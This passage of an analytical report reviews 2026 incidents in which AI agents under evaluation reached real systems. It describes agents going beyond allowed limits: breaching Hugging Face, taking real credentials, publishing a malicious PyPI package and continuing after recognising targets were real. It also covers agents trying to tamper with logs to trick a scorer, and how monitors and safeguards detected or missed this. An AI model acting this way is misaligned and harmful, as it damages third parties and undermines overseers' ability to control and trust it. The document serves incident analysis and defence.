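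On 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down another version from the same family. Staff may have missed it because it had received little traffic. Maintaining a complete inventory is the most basic task in posture management, and a gap in OpenAI's inventory left this version available for six days after the reported shutdown.

OpenAI has since expanded the automated monitoring of its agents' reasoning and tool calls. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. On 27 June, responders had let the evaluation continue despite knowing that the agents were misusing the server. The new rule could stop a lot of legitimate research if false alerts are common, and OpenAI gives no false positive rate.

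OpenAI also claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents first obtained data from Hugging Face about 76 hours after they regained internet access. But OpenAI made this claim after studying the incident and improving its detection of the same kinds of behaviour, so it is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a new kind of attack. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it.

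Independent investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises checking part of the company's account, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood Research. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents had used the message board, and their attempts to trick the evaluation's scorer included trying to tamper with logs.

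OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The decision on 27 June and the alert on 19 July fall outside that period, so the evidence about them comes mainly from OpenAI. Its account is fairly credible where it admits mistakes, since the company had little reason to invent them. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff so that they can investigate thoroughly.

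### Old transcripts at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own hacking evaluations. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, the earliest of them from April:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data.
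- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry. The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model broke into another company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner had left the connection open. The models therefore mostly treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, although it criticises how far Mythos 5 went to publish its package.

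The traces contained clear signals that a monitor reading the agents' reasoning as it appeared could have used to raise an alert. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the company's system was real, then continued. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then talked itself out of believing that it was. These agents wrote down what they were about to do, but agents don't always do so, as Jia and colleagues found in their banking tests.

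Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had mostly reviewed samples of evaluation transcripts after the runs had finished. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The three incidents involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. A random 1% sample of the runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of them.

Checking every run would have been manageable with an accurate detector. A detector with a 0.01% false positive rate would have raised about 14 false alerts across all the runs, so if it also caught all six real cases, about 30% of its alerts would have been correct. At a 1% rate, it would have raised about 1,400 false alerts. These figures don't apply to ordinary agents, because hacking evaluations encourage the behaviour that caused the incidents.

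Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking evaluations that day. It has since added several safeguards:

- A classifier checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.
- Outside evaluators that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must verify that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, unless the test needs internet access.
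- Prompts must state which targets and actions are allowed. They should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that it has no access.
- Evaluators must monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during the run, and end the run if it goes out of scope.

The company also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By 31 August, it had resumed hacking evaluations and most of the training, but some environments remained paused for manual review.

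Sealing the test environment wouldn't prevent every such incident. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during an evaluation in which the institute's testers had deliberately given it access. In such tests, only clear limits and live monitoring can help.

### Comparing the delays

| Case | What the thief or agents reached | Who noticed, and how | Time to detection | What changed |
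|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Salesforce data, possibly from over 700 organisations; a few email accounts | Not disclosed | Up to 11 days for Salesforce; up to 19 for email | Salesloft and Google revoked tokens; Salesforce removed the app |
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | Systems at other organisations | Anthropic; exact signal not disclosed | Not disclosed | Anthropic banned accounts and added classifiers |
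| EchoLeak, 2025 | No known victims | Outside researchers, by testing | Not applicable | Microsoft fixed the flaw |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026: the victim | 41 servers, four private code repositories, five customer datasets | Hugging Face, from a combination of security signals | About two days | Hugging Face replaced credentials and sped up its alerts |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026: the operator | The same systems, plus OpenAI's own infrastructure | OpenAI, from unusual requests involving its identity systems | Eight days | OpenAI stopped the models, cut network access and expanded monitoring |
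| Anthropic's evaluations, from April 2026 | Systems at three companies | Anthropic, by reviewing old transcripts | Three to four months for the earliest | Anthropic paused evaluations and added live blocking |

The times run from the first known access, so the real delays could be longer. They are also weak evidence of how well monitoring works for ordinary customers, because OpenAI and Anthropic had turned off some of their usual safeguards for the evaluations. Both companies say those safeguards would have flagged or blocked the behaviour.

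OpenAI's agents also accessed a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, in June 2026, but OpenAI didn't learn of this until August. By then, it had spent weeks reconstructing what its agents had done in July, so investigating the July incident evidently didn't quickly reveal the June one.

The quickest response in these cases came from PyPI, whose security systems automatically removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 systems. The removal didn't lead anyone to the evaluation that had produced the package. PyPI could remove the package without knowing that an AI agent had made it, but stopping the agent required someone to trace the package back to Anthropic.

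### Incidents that nobody reports

Anthropic's models broke into three companies. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in. Without the review, these incidents might still be unknown. Two disclosures prompted the review. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, OpenAI identified itself as the source on 21 July, and Anthropic started looking on 23 July. A company that hasn't searched its old transcripts can't treat a lack of known incidents as evidence that its agents have behaved well.

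Undetected attacks also make detection look faster than it is. If a company suffers ten break-ins, finds four after an average of five days and never finds the other six, its reports will give an average detection time of five days. The attacks it missed could be the most unusual ones, so published cases probably overstate how well companies detect novel attacks.

It is also hard to tell which of the later changes helped. OpenAI changed its network controls, monitoring, model training and emergency procedures at around the same time. If it has fewer incidents next year, any of these changes could be the reason. Running fewer risky evaluations could also be the reason, because a paused evaluation produces no incidents whether or not its new safeguards work.

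OpenAI is adding automated probes to check regularly that its controls are working. It could run some of them unannounced, simulating a harmless breach to measure how long staff take to notice it and pause the agents responsible. If it published those times and the number of false alerts, outsiders could judge the new procedures without waiting for another real breach.
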